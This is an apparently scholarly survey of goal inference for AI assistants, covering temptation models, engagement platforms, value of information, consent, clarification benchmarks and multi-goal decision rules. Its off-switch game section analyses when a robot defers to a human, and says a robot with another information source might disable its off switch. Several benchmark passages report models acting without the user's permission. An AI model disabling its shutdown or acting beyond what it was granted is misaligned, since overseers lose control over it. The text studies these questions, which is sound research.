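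Biases can make behaviour more informative about goals, but a wrong model of the bias can lead to poor inferences, according to a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan that De Peuter and Kaski cite. The sophisticated walker's detour illustrates both points. A consistent planner would have no reason to take it, so it is strong evidence of temptation. But if the walker was only looking for noodles, inferring temptation from the detour would be a mistake.

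### A test with goals that stay fixed

Laidlaw and colleagues tried explicit goal inference on a much larger scale with their Minecraft assistant. There are too many possible houses for the assistant to list them all and update the probability of each, so a neural network uses the history of play to estimate the probability of each type of block at every location. It also predicts the player's next action. The assistant then searches through sequences of moves, averaging the reward over the likely houses. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so placing a block that has a 70 per cent chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average.

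Separating prediction from action made a large difference. A standard learning algorithm that had to pick up both from the reward alone mostly learned that placing blocks tends to be a mistake. Even with extra help in training, its assistant built about 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero.

The model of how people choose actions also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of how people play and compared them with 18 recorded sessions by five people. A model trained to approximate noisy rationality was the worst at predicting what people did. It finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas people finished 25 per cent. Models that imitated the recordings predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best had built 41 per cent after ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for people. The most useful model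 was a hybrid that searched for good moves but favoured those a human would make. It reached 75 per cent in ten minutes and still predicted single actions fairly well. An assistant may therefore be able to learn from examples how people fall short of the ideal, without researchers naming each bias.

With the hybrid as its simulated partner, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Assistants trained by imitation, in ways that resemble how developers train coding tools and chatbots, saved only four or five actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then had each participant build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with an imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0.

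These are good results, but the goal was fixed and nobody was tempted away from it. The researchers also knew the right answer, because they chose the house for every training game, and they used it to correct the network's guesses. An assistant that watches someone walk past a bakery can't learn this way, because nobody has told it the person's actual goal.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

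Without a blueprint, even unlimited observation may not be enough to infer a person's goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an assistant that knows a person's complete policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in every situation. The assistant tries to split this policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$.

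Too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$. The following pairs all predict exactly what the person near the bakery does, including the detours.

| Planner | Reward function | Help that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead but yields when cake is near | Avoiding cake is good | Suggest routes that avoid the bakery |
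| The same planner, but applied to the opposite of whatever reward it receives | Avoiding cake is bad | Steer the person towards the bakery |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop the person from doing what they do |
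| Behaves this way whatever the reward | Nothing matters | None |

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that Occam's razor does not favour the sensible pair in the top row. A program that describes the simplest pair that fits can apply the planner to the reward function to get the person's policy, and a few more lines will turn that policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes only a few lines, so the pair in the second row is about as simple as the one in the first, although it has the opposite goal.

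Mistakes of this kind could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about regret, which is the gap between how well an action serves a goal and how well the best possible action would have served it. If the assistant knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function it cannot rule out would give it at least half of the maximum possible regret.

The proof assumes a programming language in which those extra lines are short, and one could invent a language in which they aren't. It also shows only that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, because a description of human biases needs so much detail. But even if they are wrong, the reversed pair remains, and an assistant can't use simplicity to decide whether to avoid the bakery or seek it out.

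The noisy-rational formula contains a small version of the same problem. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Evans and colleagues avoid this by not allowing $\alpha$ to be negative, which assumes that people tend towards what they value. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but no observation of the walker could confirm it, because a person who reliably pursued what they disvalued would behave the same way.

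Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, despite the theorem, a few modest normative assumptions may be enough to infer goals when combined with data. These assumptions are beliefs about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and they can't come from the behaviour itself. People constantly judge one another's goals and often agree, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a promising attempt to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it until it fits someone's systematic mistakes.

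They give a poker example in which one such assumption is not enough. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. If she wants his money, she calls because he would need a rare hand to beat her. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she calls because she infers from his confidence that he has that rare hand. The two goals are opposites, but calling is a sensible way to pursue either. Her behaviour in other hands, or the reasoning that led to the call, could reveal which goal she has, but interpreting that evidence takes further assumptions.

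Modest assumptions probably rule out the absurd pairs, but it is less clear that they settle the bakery case. "The person wants to avoid cake and sometimes yields" is a reasonable account, but so is "the person wants cake and sometimes feels guilty about it", and people who agree that humans are roughly rational may still disagree about which impulse is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

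### Counting only choices that never reverse

One response is to give up on modelling how people turn goals into choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a rule that uses only people's choices to judge what benefits them. The rule ranks option $x$ above option $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the circumstances, including those that would not normally affect the options' value, such as their order on a menu or how far ahead the person decides.

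Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit at the bakery but fruit over cake when planning the day at breakfast. The rule then ranks neither above the other. If the same person never takes stale cake when either of the others is available, the rule ranks both above stale cake. An assistant that follows the rule can therefore refuse stale cake on the person's behalf without a theory of temptation. The rule assumes much less than a full model of the planner, but it still makes the normative assumption that consistent choices are good ones. If someone always chose the worst option, the rule would rank that option highest.

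The rule does not rank options when people are torn between them, which is when an assistant most needs a ranking. A single mistake is also enough to remove a ranking, and a person who makes mistakes in 10 per cent of their choices has only a 12 per cent chance of making 20 choices in a row without a reversal. So an assistant would first have to estimate how often the person makes mistakes.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that the person made while misunderstanding the options. For example, an American visitor to London might look left, see no traffic and step in front of a car coming from the right. Few would object to discarding that choice, because the visitor did not mean to be hit. Discarding the choices about cake made at the bakery's door is harder to justify, because the analyst has to decide that temptation is a kind of mistake, and the rule was meant to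 avoid that sort of judgement.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the wider habit of treating a person as a rational inner agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, whose true preferences will appear once the errors are removed. They imagine a cafeteria customer who takes cake if it is at the front of the display and fruit if it isn't. Even with perfect reasoning, attention and self-control, he might still choose differently depending on where the cake is. Seeing the cake first may make him want it more, which is not an error of reasoning.

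Their objection has little force against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which doesn't need an inner agent. It applies more directly to Evans and colleagues, who take the undiscounted rewards to be what the walker really wants. But sometimes a person has already shown which of their goals they endorse. A smoker who says they want to quit, throws away their cigarettes and regrets buying more has given an assistant good reason to treat smoking as a lapse, even without a theory of an inner self. The cafeteria customer has given no such reason, so it is safer to say that he has two goals and that the display affects which one he acts on.

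### What time spent reveals

Online platforms often infer users' goals by assuming that people spend longer on what they value more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this assumption can harm users even if the platform only wants to make them happy. The paper compares such a platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of chips because a guest keeps emptying it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

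Their user has two selves. The impulsive one, system 1, goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability $p$. When it doesn't, the deliberate one, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all. It gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each item until its interest runs out, and after each item it remains interested with probability $q$. All the while, the user gives up other activities worth $W$ per item. The expected net value of a visit, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are

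$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when system 2 wants to leave but system 1 keeps going. If $\mathbb{E}[S]$ would be negative, the user stays away. With $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give these results.

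| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Almost too tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A visit of about ten items can be worth 10 to the user or almost nothing, and the platform cannot tell which from the length of the visit. If it keeps making content more tempting, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when temptation is the only thing that varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. But if more tempting content is also more valuable to system 2, the user can benefit from it up to a point.

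In this model, the decision to visit is better evidence than the time spent, much as the detour was better evidence than the cake. It is still weak evidence, since a user who gains only 0.1 from each visit keeps coming back. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones from the start, so Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection applies to them too.

Users may be able to steer a platform even if it keeps optimising for engagement. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) adapts the two-system model to ask how far ahead a user has to look for steering to be worthwhile. In this version, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm estimates the user's type and recommends whatever that type will spend the most time on. In one of Shirali's examples,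 someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The songs hold the listener's attention for longer, so the algorithm favours them.

The listener can refuse the singer's songs, but each refusal means going without music they would have enjoyed somewhat. Suppose that calm music gives a reward of $r_b$ each time and the singer gives $r_a$, which is smaller. The listener multiplies rewards by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. Accepting the singer every time is worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. If one refusal is enough to reveal the listener's type, refusing once and then hearing calm music from the next step onwards is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is therefore better only if $\gamma > r_a/r_b$. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which has to be longer than

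$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, the listener has to look more than two steps ahead. If the singer is worth 8, they have to look more than five steps ahead, and if 9, more than ten. So the listener has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is almost as good as the one they want. A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps treating them as someone who wants the singer. These thresholds apply when such listeners are too rare to affect what the algorithm recommends by default.

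Shirali's listener has to teach an algorithm that has a different goal, whereas the paperclip maker in the assistance game had a robot that shared the same goal. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that listeners know their own rewards, that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, and that a listener's interests stay fixed during a session, although the same person may want the singer in the evening.

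Shirali also considers a button that lets the user signal disinterest at a small cost $c$. The required horizon then falls to

$$\frac{r_b - (\ell r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a},$$

where $\ell$ is the time the user spends on the wanted item divided by the time they spend on the tempting one. If the singer holds the listener for twice as long as calm music, then $\ell$ is one half. With rewards of 10 and 8 and a cost of 1, the horizon drops from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps because the listener no longer has to give up all of the singer's songs to make the point. But if the singer holds the listener for ten times as long, even a button that costs only 0.2 lowers the horizon just to 4.7, so it brings the least relief to the users whom temptation holds the longest.

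## Deciding whether to ask, act or leave things alone

When someone's behaviour fits two opposite goals, an assistant can often find out which one they have by asking. But answering takes up their time, and the answer may be wrong. The assistant can also act on its best guess or leave things as they are.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an assistant is tidying someone's photo library and could permanently delete thousands of near-duplicates. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the owner would welcome this (worth +10) and a 30 per cent chance that they would miss the pictures (worth −20). Leaving the library alone is worth 0. Deleting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so an assistant that couldn't ask should delete them, though the margin is small.

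If it asks and the owner answers reliably, it deletes the photos only when the owner wants that. This is worth 7, or 6 after subtracting 1 for the interruption. But the owner may be distracted, or may not realise which photos the assistant means. If the answer is wrong with probability $e$, asking is worth

$$0.7(1-e) \times 10 - 0.3e \times 20 - 1 = 6 - 13e.$$

Asking is therefore better than acting until $e$ reaches about 38 per cent. Above 46 per cent, even a question that took no time or effort would be useless, because the assistant would do better to delete the photos whatever the owner said.

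The best choice also depends on how confident the assistant is that the owner would welcome the deletion.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Leave alone if confidence is below | Ask if it is between | Act if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% and 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 27% | 27% and 89% | 89% |
| 30% | 54% | 54% and 76% | 76% |

Making mistakes less harmful can also remove the need to ask. If the assistant moves the photos to a bin that the owner can restore them from, the loss might fall from 20 to 2. Acting at once is then worth 6.4, slightly more than asking.

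Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned it into a rule for AI agents. If $b$ is what the agent believes about the user's goal, $b_y$ is what it would believe after hearing answer $y$, and $V$ is the expected value of the best action under a given belief, then a question $q$ is worth

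$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Under one rule, an agent asks the question whose benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question's benefit exceeds that burden. A language model estimates the probabilities this requires by simulating how the user might reply. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, does not account for the stakes. When a test mixed guessing an animal (worth 1) with diagnosing a patient (worth 10), the rule scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49.

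Someone must still decide that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal and that each question carries a penalty of 0.01, although Dong and colleagues describe their method as parameter-free. A principal with several goals may not have such figures.

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value of a perfect answer equals the expected regret of acting now, which in the photo example is 0.3 × 20 = 6. People seem to roughly follow the same logic. In the study, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if the list was long and the customer's taste unclear. If the list was short, they tended to recite all of it.

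A second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised people's rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet did not raise it further. Making mistakes more serious raised it by only about 4 points. The scenes were imagined, and people may ask less in practice. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a shared task rarely asked about ambiguous phrases and preferred to act on an assumption, although some of the ambiguities caused confusion later.

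### The off-switch game

The same calculation gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to let it continue or switch it off. As in the assistance game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows the action's value, $U_a$, so the robot has to rely on probabilities.

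A rational human lets the action go ahead only when $U_a$ is not negative. Waiting then beats the robot's next best choice by

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\Pr(U_a > 0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\Pr(U_a < 0)\}.$$

With the photo figures, the two terms are 7 and 6, so $\Delta$ is 6. This again equals the value of a perfect answer, since waiting has no penalty in this game. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot can infer from being switched off that the action would have been a mistake, so it doesn't need a built-in instinct to obey.

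This incentive disappears if the robot is certain and the human sometimes errs. A robot that is sure its action is worth +10 can learn nothing by waiting, and loses 10 every time the human stops it by mistake. For cases in between, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a bell-shaped belief about $U_a$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

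Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were triggered at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should therefore not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about its task and the child's presses would be poor evidence of whether it is driving badly.

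A designer can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure, because a robot with no idea what the human wants cannot choose a sensible action to propose. The more options it has, the more value it loses. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about $U_a$. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) applies the game to any decision that an agent can hand to a person, and concludes that whether the agent defers depends on its confidence in its own judgement and in the person's.

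Both versions of the calculation assume that the person has a right answer to give. But the owner of the photos may feel sentimental on Sunday and sick of the clutter on Monday. An answer given on either day would be sincere, so it is hard to say what would count as a wrong one, and $e$ no longer has a clear meaning.

### When a question creates the preference

Sometimes a person has no preference until somebody asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave an example in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They showed 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing \$1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing \$2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they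 would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

Of the 173 students, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people who choose between bets give the odds more weight. An assistant would have judged these students cautious if it had asked which bet they preferred, but adventurous if it had asked for prices. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, so they may not have had a preference before they were asked.

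This doesn't make all answers arbitrary. The two bets differ in expected value by only one cent, and hardly anyone would price \$4 above \$400. The wording of a question matters most when the options are unfamiliar, or are close in overall value but very different in kind, such as surgery and years of medication. An assistant can ask in two ways and see whether the answers agree. The owner of a photo library might keep quite different photos when asked "Which should I keep?" than when asked "Which should I delete?" If so, the assistant can point out the difference or try the change on one album first. It also shouldn't treat the first answer as settled, since the assistant's wording may have influenced what the person now wants.

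### Acting within consent

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, has sketched an assistant that does only what a person has knowingly consented to, and otherwise does nothing, instead of estimating the person's values and maximising them. Demski imagines a golem that hates every moment of its existence but believes that it loves life. An assistant serving the golem's deeper preferences might kill it. An assistant that respected its autonomy might talk to it about what it wants, but would not kill it or try to persuade it that it wants to die.

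Demski also describes a household robot that sits still until it is confident that its owner has read the instruction booklet. The owner can then give it orders or invite it to discuss how they might work together. In that discussion, the robot doesn't ask questions that pry into the owner's private life, even if they would tell it the most. Asking can itself be an intrusion, and a calculation that counts only the time a question takes would leave that out.

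A robot can infer consent. If it knows that its owner likes cream in their coffee, it can add the cream without asking. Requiring explicit consent for everything would mean that the owner had to approve every movement of the robot's arm. But a yes given under duress does not count as consent. The robot needs to be more confident that it has consent for important matters, so in practice it would usually have to ask about them.

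Demski admits several difficulties with relying on informed consent. To infer consent, the robot has to work out what its owner believes and wants, so it again has to separate the owner's goals from their mistakes. It also needs a rule for which consequences the owner has to understand. If the robot walks to the shop for bananas, it slightly changes the weather and therefore which cities hurricanes will hit years later, but nobody expects the owner to approve that. A baby cannot consent to a nappy change, even when it needs one. An action that affects the whole future might need everyone's consent, which would be impossible to get.

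One reader of the proposal objected that people value autonomy, so an assistant that learned their values correctly would respect it anyway. Demski replied that consent is a useful safeguard in case the learning goes wrong. This is a good reply in the golem's case, because an assistant that misjudges the golem's values would kill it, but one that needs consent and finds none would leave it alone. The reply is less convincing for the baby, who is worse off if the robot does nothing.

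People also disagree about how far consent extends. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 pm, and the user has either asked for this or only asked the assistant to check tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back. Across twelve pairs of this kind, the share of three student judges' votes that favoured acting fell from 81 to 53 per cent when the user had not requested the action. The rate at which ten language models chose to act fell by between 78 and 100 percentage points. The models treated the wording of the request as a strict limit, while the students often inferred broader consent. The unrequested cases also show that an assistant may need permission even when it has all the facts.

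### Support without domination

Consent is especially hard to establish with people who communicate very little, but their families and doctors have long had to make decisions with them. *Supported Decision-Making*, by McCarthy and Howard, discusses Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie has few words. She may misunderstand him, and he may be unable to correct her. She worries most about replacing his view with her own.

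Leaving every medical decision to Charlie would not work, because anyone who deals with him has to interpret what he means. Under another approach, substituted judgement, a helper imagines what he would choose if he had all the relevant information and could process it. But a person with such different abilities might want different things, and the helper never has to consult Charlie himself. In *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007), a US appeals court moved further from patients' wishes by holding that decisions for patients who had never had legal capacity should rest on their best interests. The court reasoned that their true wishes were impossible to know, although the patients in the case had stated clear wishes.

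In supported decision-making, the person and the helper reach the decision together. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compare the helper to a mental prosthesis, which supplies the tools that someone needs to pursue their own idea of a good life. McCarthy and Howard think that this comparison still treats deciding alone as the ideal and leaves too little room for real collaboration. Their main concern is domination, which occurs when someone else can redirect a person's decisions without having to respond to that person's feelings and values. A helper may influence a decision a great deal without dominating, provided that these conditions hold:

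- The helper can publicly justify the decision by the person's own outlook, including attachments and dislikes that the person has never put into words.
- The person has had a chance to contest both the decision and the helper's authority.
- Nothing the person does can be read as contesting it.
- The person regularly has a chance to confirm that this is the right helper.
- The person can reject a helper without giving a reason.

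The third condition looks the weakest, because somebody has to decide what counts as contesting. A helper who favours an operation may see a quiet patient as content when a nurse would see resignation. Such errors lean towards what the helper wants, so asking again will not average them out. McCarthy and Howard therefore want third parties, such as a doctor, an advocate or a social worker, to form their own view of what the person wants and to challenge the helper. But if the disagreement cannot be resolved, they think third parties still have some obligation to defer to the helper's interpretation. Demski's household robot also acts on its own interpretation of its owner's wishes, but it has no third party to challenge it.

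### Whom to ask in a group, and who speaks for a river

In a group, one member may have the information, another the authority, and a third may be the one affected by the result. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to delete an old customer archive. The manager may have the authority to approve the deletion without knowing what the legal department needs. If each of three departments has an independent 10 per cent chance of still needing the archive, there is about a 27 per cent chance that at least one does. The assistant should therefore put questions of fact to the people whose answers are most likely to change the decision, and questions of permission to whoever has the authority. If the departments want different things, further questions may clarify the conflict, but somebody will still have to choose between them.

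Demski suggests asking for consent only from the people an action affects. If they all have to agree, it can still be very hard to do anything. When each of ten people independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, at least one will object about 40 per cent of the time. A group can avoid giving everyone a veto by letting all ten raise objections and naming one person to decide.

Legal systems differ in who may speak for an ecosystem. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 and two representatives, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes connected with the river. Ecuador's 2008 constitution allows anyone to call on the authorities to enforce the rights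 of nature. This makes it harder for one guardian to dominate, but it leaves the authorities without a single account of what the forest or river needs.

McCarthy and Howard's conditions apply only partly to a river. Its guardians can publicly justify their decisions by pointing to its flow, fish and water quality, and other people can challenge those decisions. But the river cannot reject its guardians, and the closest equivalent to an objection is a fall in fish numbers.

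### Do language models notice when to ask?

Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. The models may be worse at noticing ambiguity than the 60 to 80 per cent result suggests, since many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous.

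Longer tasks are harder because an assistant may find out what is missing only after it has started. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. The models could ask a simulated human, which supplied a detail only when asked about it. These are the shares of tasks each model completed at least once in three attempts.

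| Model | Database, full details | Database, had to ask | Programming, full details | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is steep partly because a model had to recover every missing detail to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 61 per cent of them in the database tasks, but a model with a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four details would find all four only 14 per cent of the time. The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14 per cent of the missing database details, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59 per cent, but only 36 per cent of its questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for relevant questions and penalising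 it for irrelevant ones. It completed more tasks, and training on either database work or programming improved its questions in the other. But every missing detail had one correct value stored in a file, so the benchmark does not test how models handle a principal who has not made up their mind.

Asking more questions does not always improve results further. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from the instructions for 285 multi-step tasks. On one set of 100, letting the models ask a simulated user raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, although GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its attempts and Sonnet in 73 per cent. Sonnet also asked fewer questions when it did ask.

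Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. When told that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points on a measure of partial progress. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 and gained 16.7. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. So Sonnet took into account how available the user was, and seems to have dropped the less useful questions first.

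Models are also less cautious when they act than when they judge. Pochampally first showed ten recent models proposed actions and asked whether to take them, seek permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten consulted the user less often when acting, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 per cent of cases to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear, because the second test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. Like people, models can also answer differently depending on how a question is worded. In the judging test, equivalent wordings changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

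A short reply is enough to settle a good question. When a model simply asked for permission and Pochampally replied "yes", the model went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked about timing, the same reply led it to act only a third of the time. In *LHAW*, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

In a further test, Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules for when to act and when to ask, and they made the right decision at least 97 per cent of the time. An owner who knows they never want to lose a photo can therefore give the assistant a rule and expect it to comply. But owners have to decide what the photos are worth to them before they can write that rule, and until they do, they depend on the assistant to notice that they are undecided.

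## Choosing an action when several goals count

A principal can answer every question honestly and still want things that no single action can fully provide. For example, the people of a valley might want their reservoir to water the crops, hold back floods and support fish. The manager has to choose a water level, and has scored four possible levels from 0 to 100 on each goal (the scores are invented).

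| Water level | Crops | Flood safety | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Middle | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Low | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Empty | 10 | 65 | 40 |

The manager can cross out "empty" because "low" scores higher on every goal. One option dominates another if it is better for at least one goal and no worse for the rest. Discarding dominated options is the safest step in choosing an action, because the manager doesn't have to decide how much crops matter compared with fish. It relies on the table covering every goal and the scores being right. Engineers may need an empty reservoir to repair the dam, for instance, and the table has no column for repairs. The manager should also keep a note of "empty", because if "low" became impossible, no remaining option would dominate it.

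### Three rules that disagree

Full, middle and low each beat every rival on some goal, so choosing among them requires a rule for weighing gains on some goals against losses on others. Three common rules each lead to a different choice.

| Water level | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.7 | 30 | 45 |
| Middle | 48.3 | 45 | 50 |
| Low | 63.3 | 20 | 80 |

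A weighted average multiplies each goal's score by its weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, it picks low. The rule assumes that enough of one goal can always make up for a shortfall in another, and that somebody can say how much is enough. The result here is fragile, because full wins if the weight on crops rises from 33 to 35 per cent and the other two goals share the rest equally. The manager shouldn't rely on an average when different weights that people in the valley consider reasonable lead to different levels, or when a crop score of 20 means bankruptcies that no number of fish could make up for.

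Maximin picks the option with the highest worst score, which is middle. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this kind of rule to a game in which nature tries to minimise the player's gain. It suits a principal for whom failing badly at any goal would be unacceptable. But because only the worst score counts, maximin would rank 45 on all three goals above 44 on one and 100 on the other two. An assistant should reject it when a slightly better worst score means much lower scores on the other goals.

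Minimax regret starts from the best score available for each goal. If $s_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on goal $i$, then the regret is

$$r_i(a) = \max_b s_i(b) - s_i(a),$$

and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Full gives up nothing on crops, 40 points on flood safety and 45 on fish. Low gives up 80 points on crops, and middle gives up 50 on both crops and fish, so full wins. This rule is useful when the manager will have to face each group and explain what it lost.

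Adding an option nobody wants can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose someone proposes diverting the river around the valley, with scores of 0 for crops, 100 for flood safety and 30 for fish. None of the three rules selects the diversion. But adding it raises the best flood score to 100, so the largest regret becomes 70 for full and 55 for middle, while low stays at 80. Minimax regret now selects middle. Anyone who prefers middle therefore has a reason to propose the diversion, so an assistant should not use the rule when interested parties can add options.

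### The need for a common scale

All three rules compare scores across goals, but no fact about crops and fish makes 50 points of one equal to 50 points of the other. Changing only the crop scores gives these results.

| Change to the crop scores | Weighted average picks | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Middle | Full |
| Double them | Full | Middle | Full |
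| Halve them | Low | Full | Low |
| Add 30 to each | Low | Low | Full |

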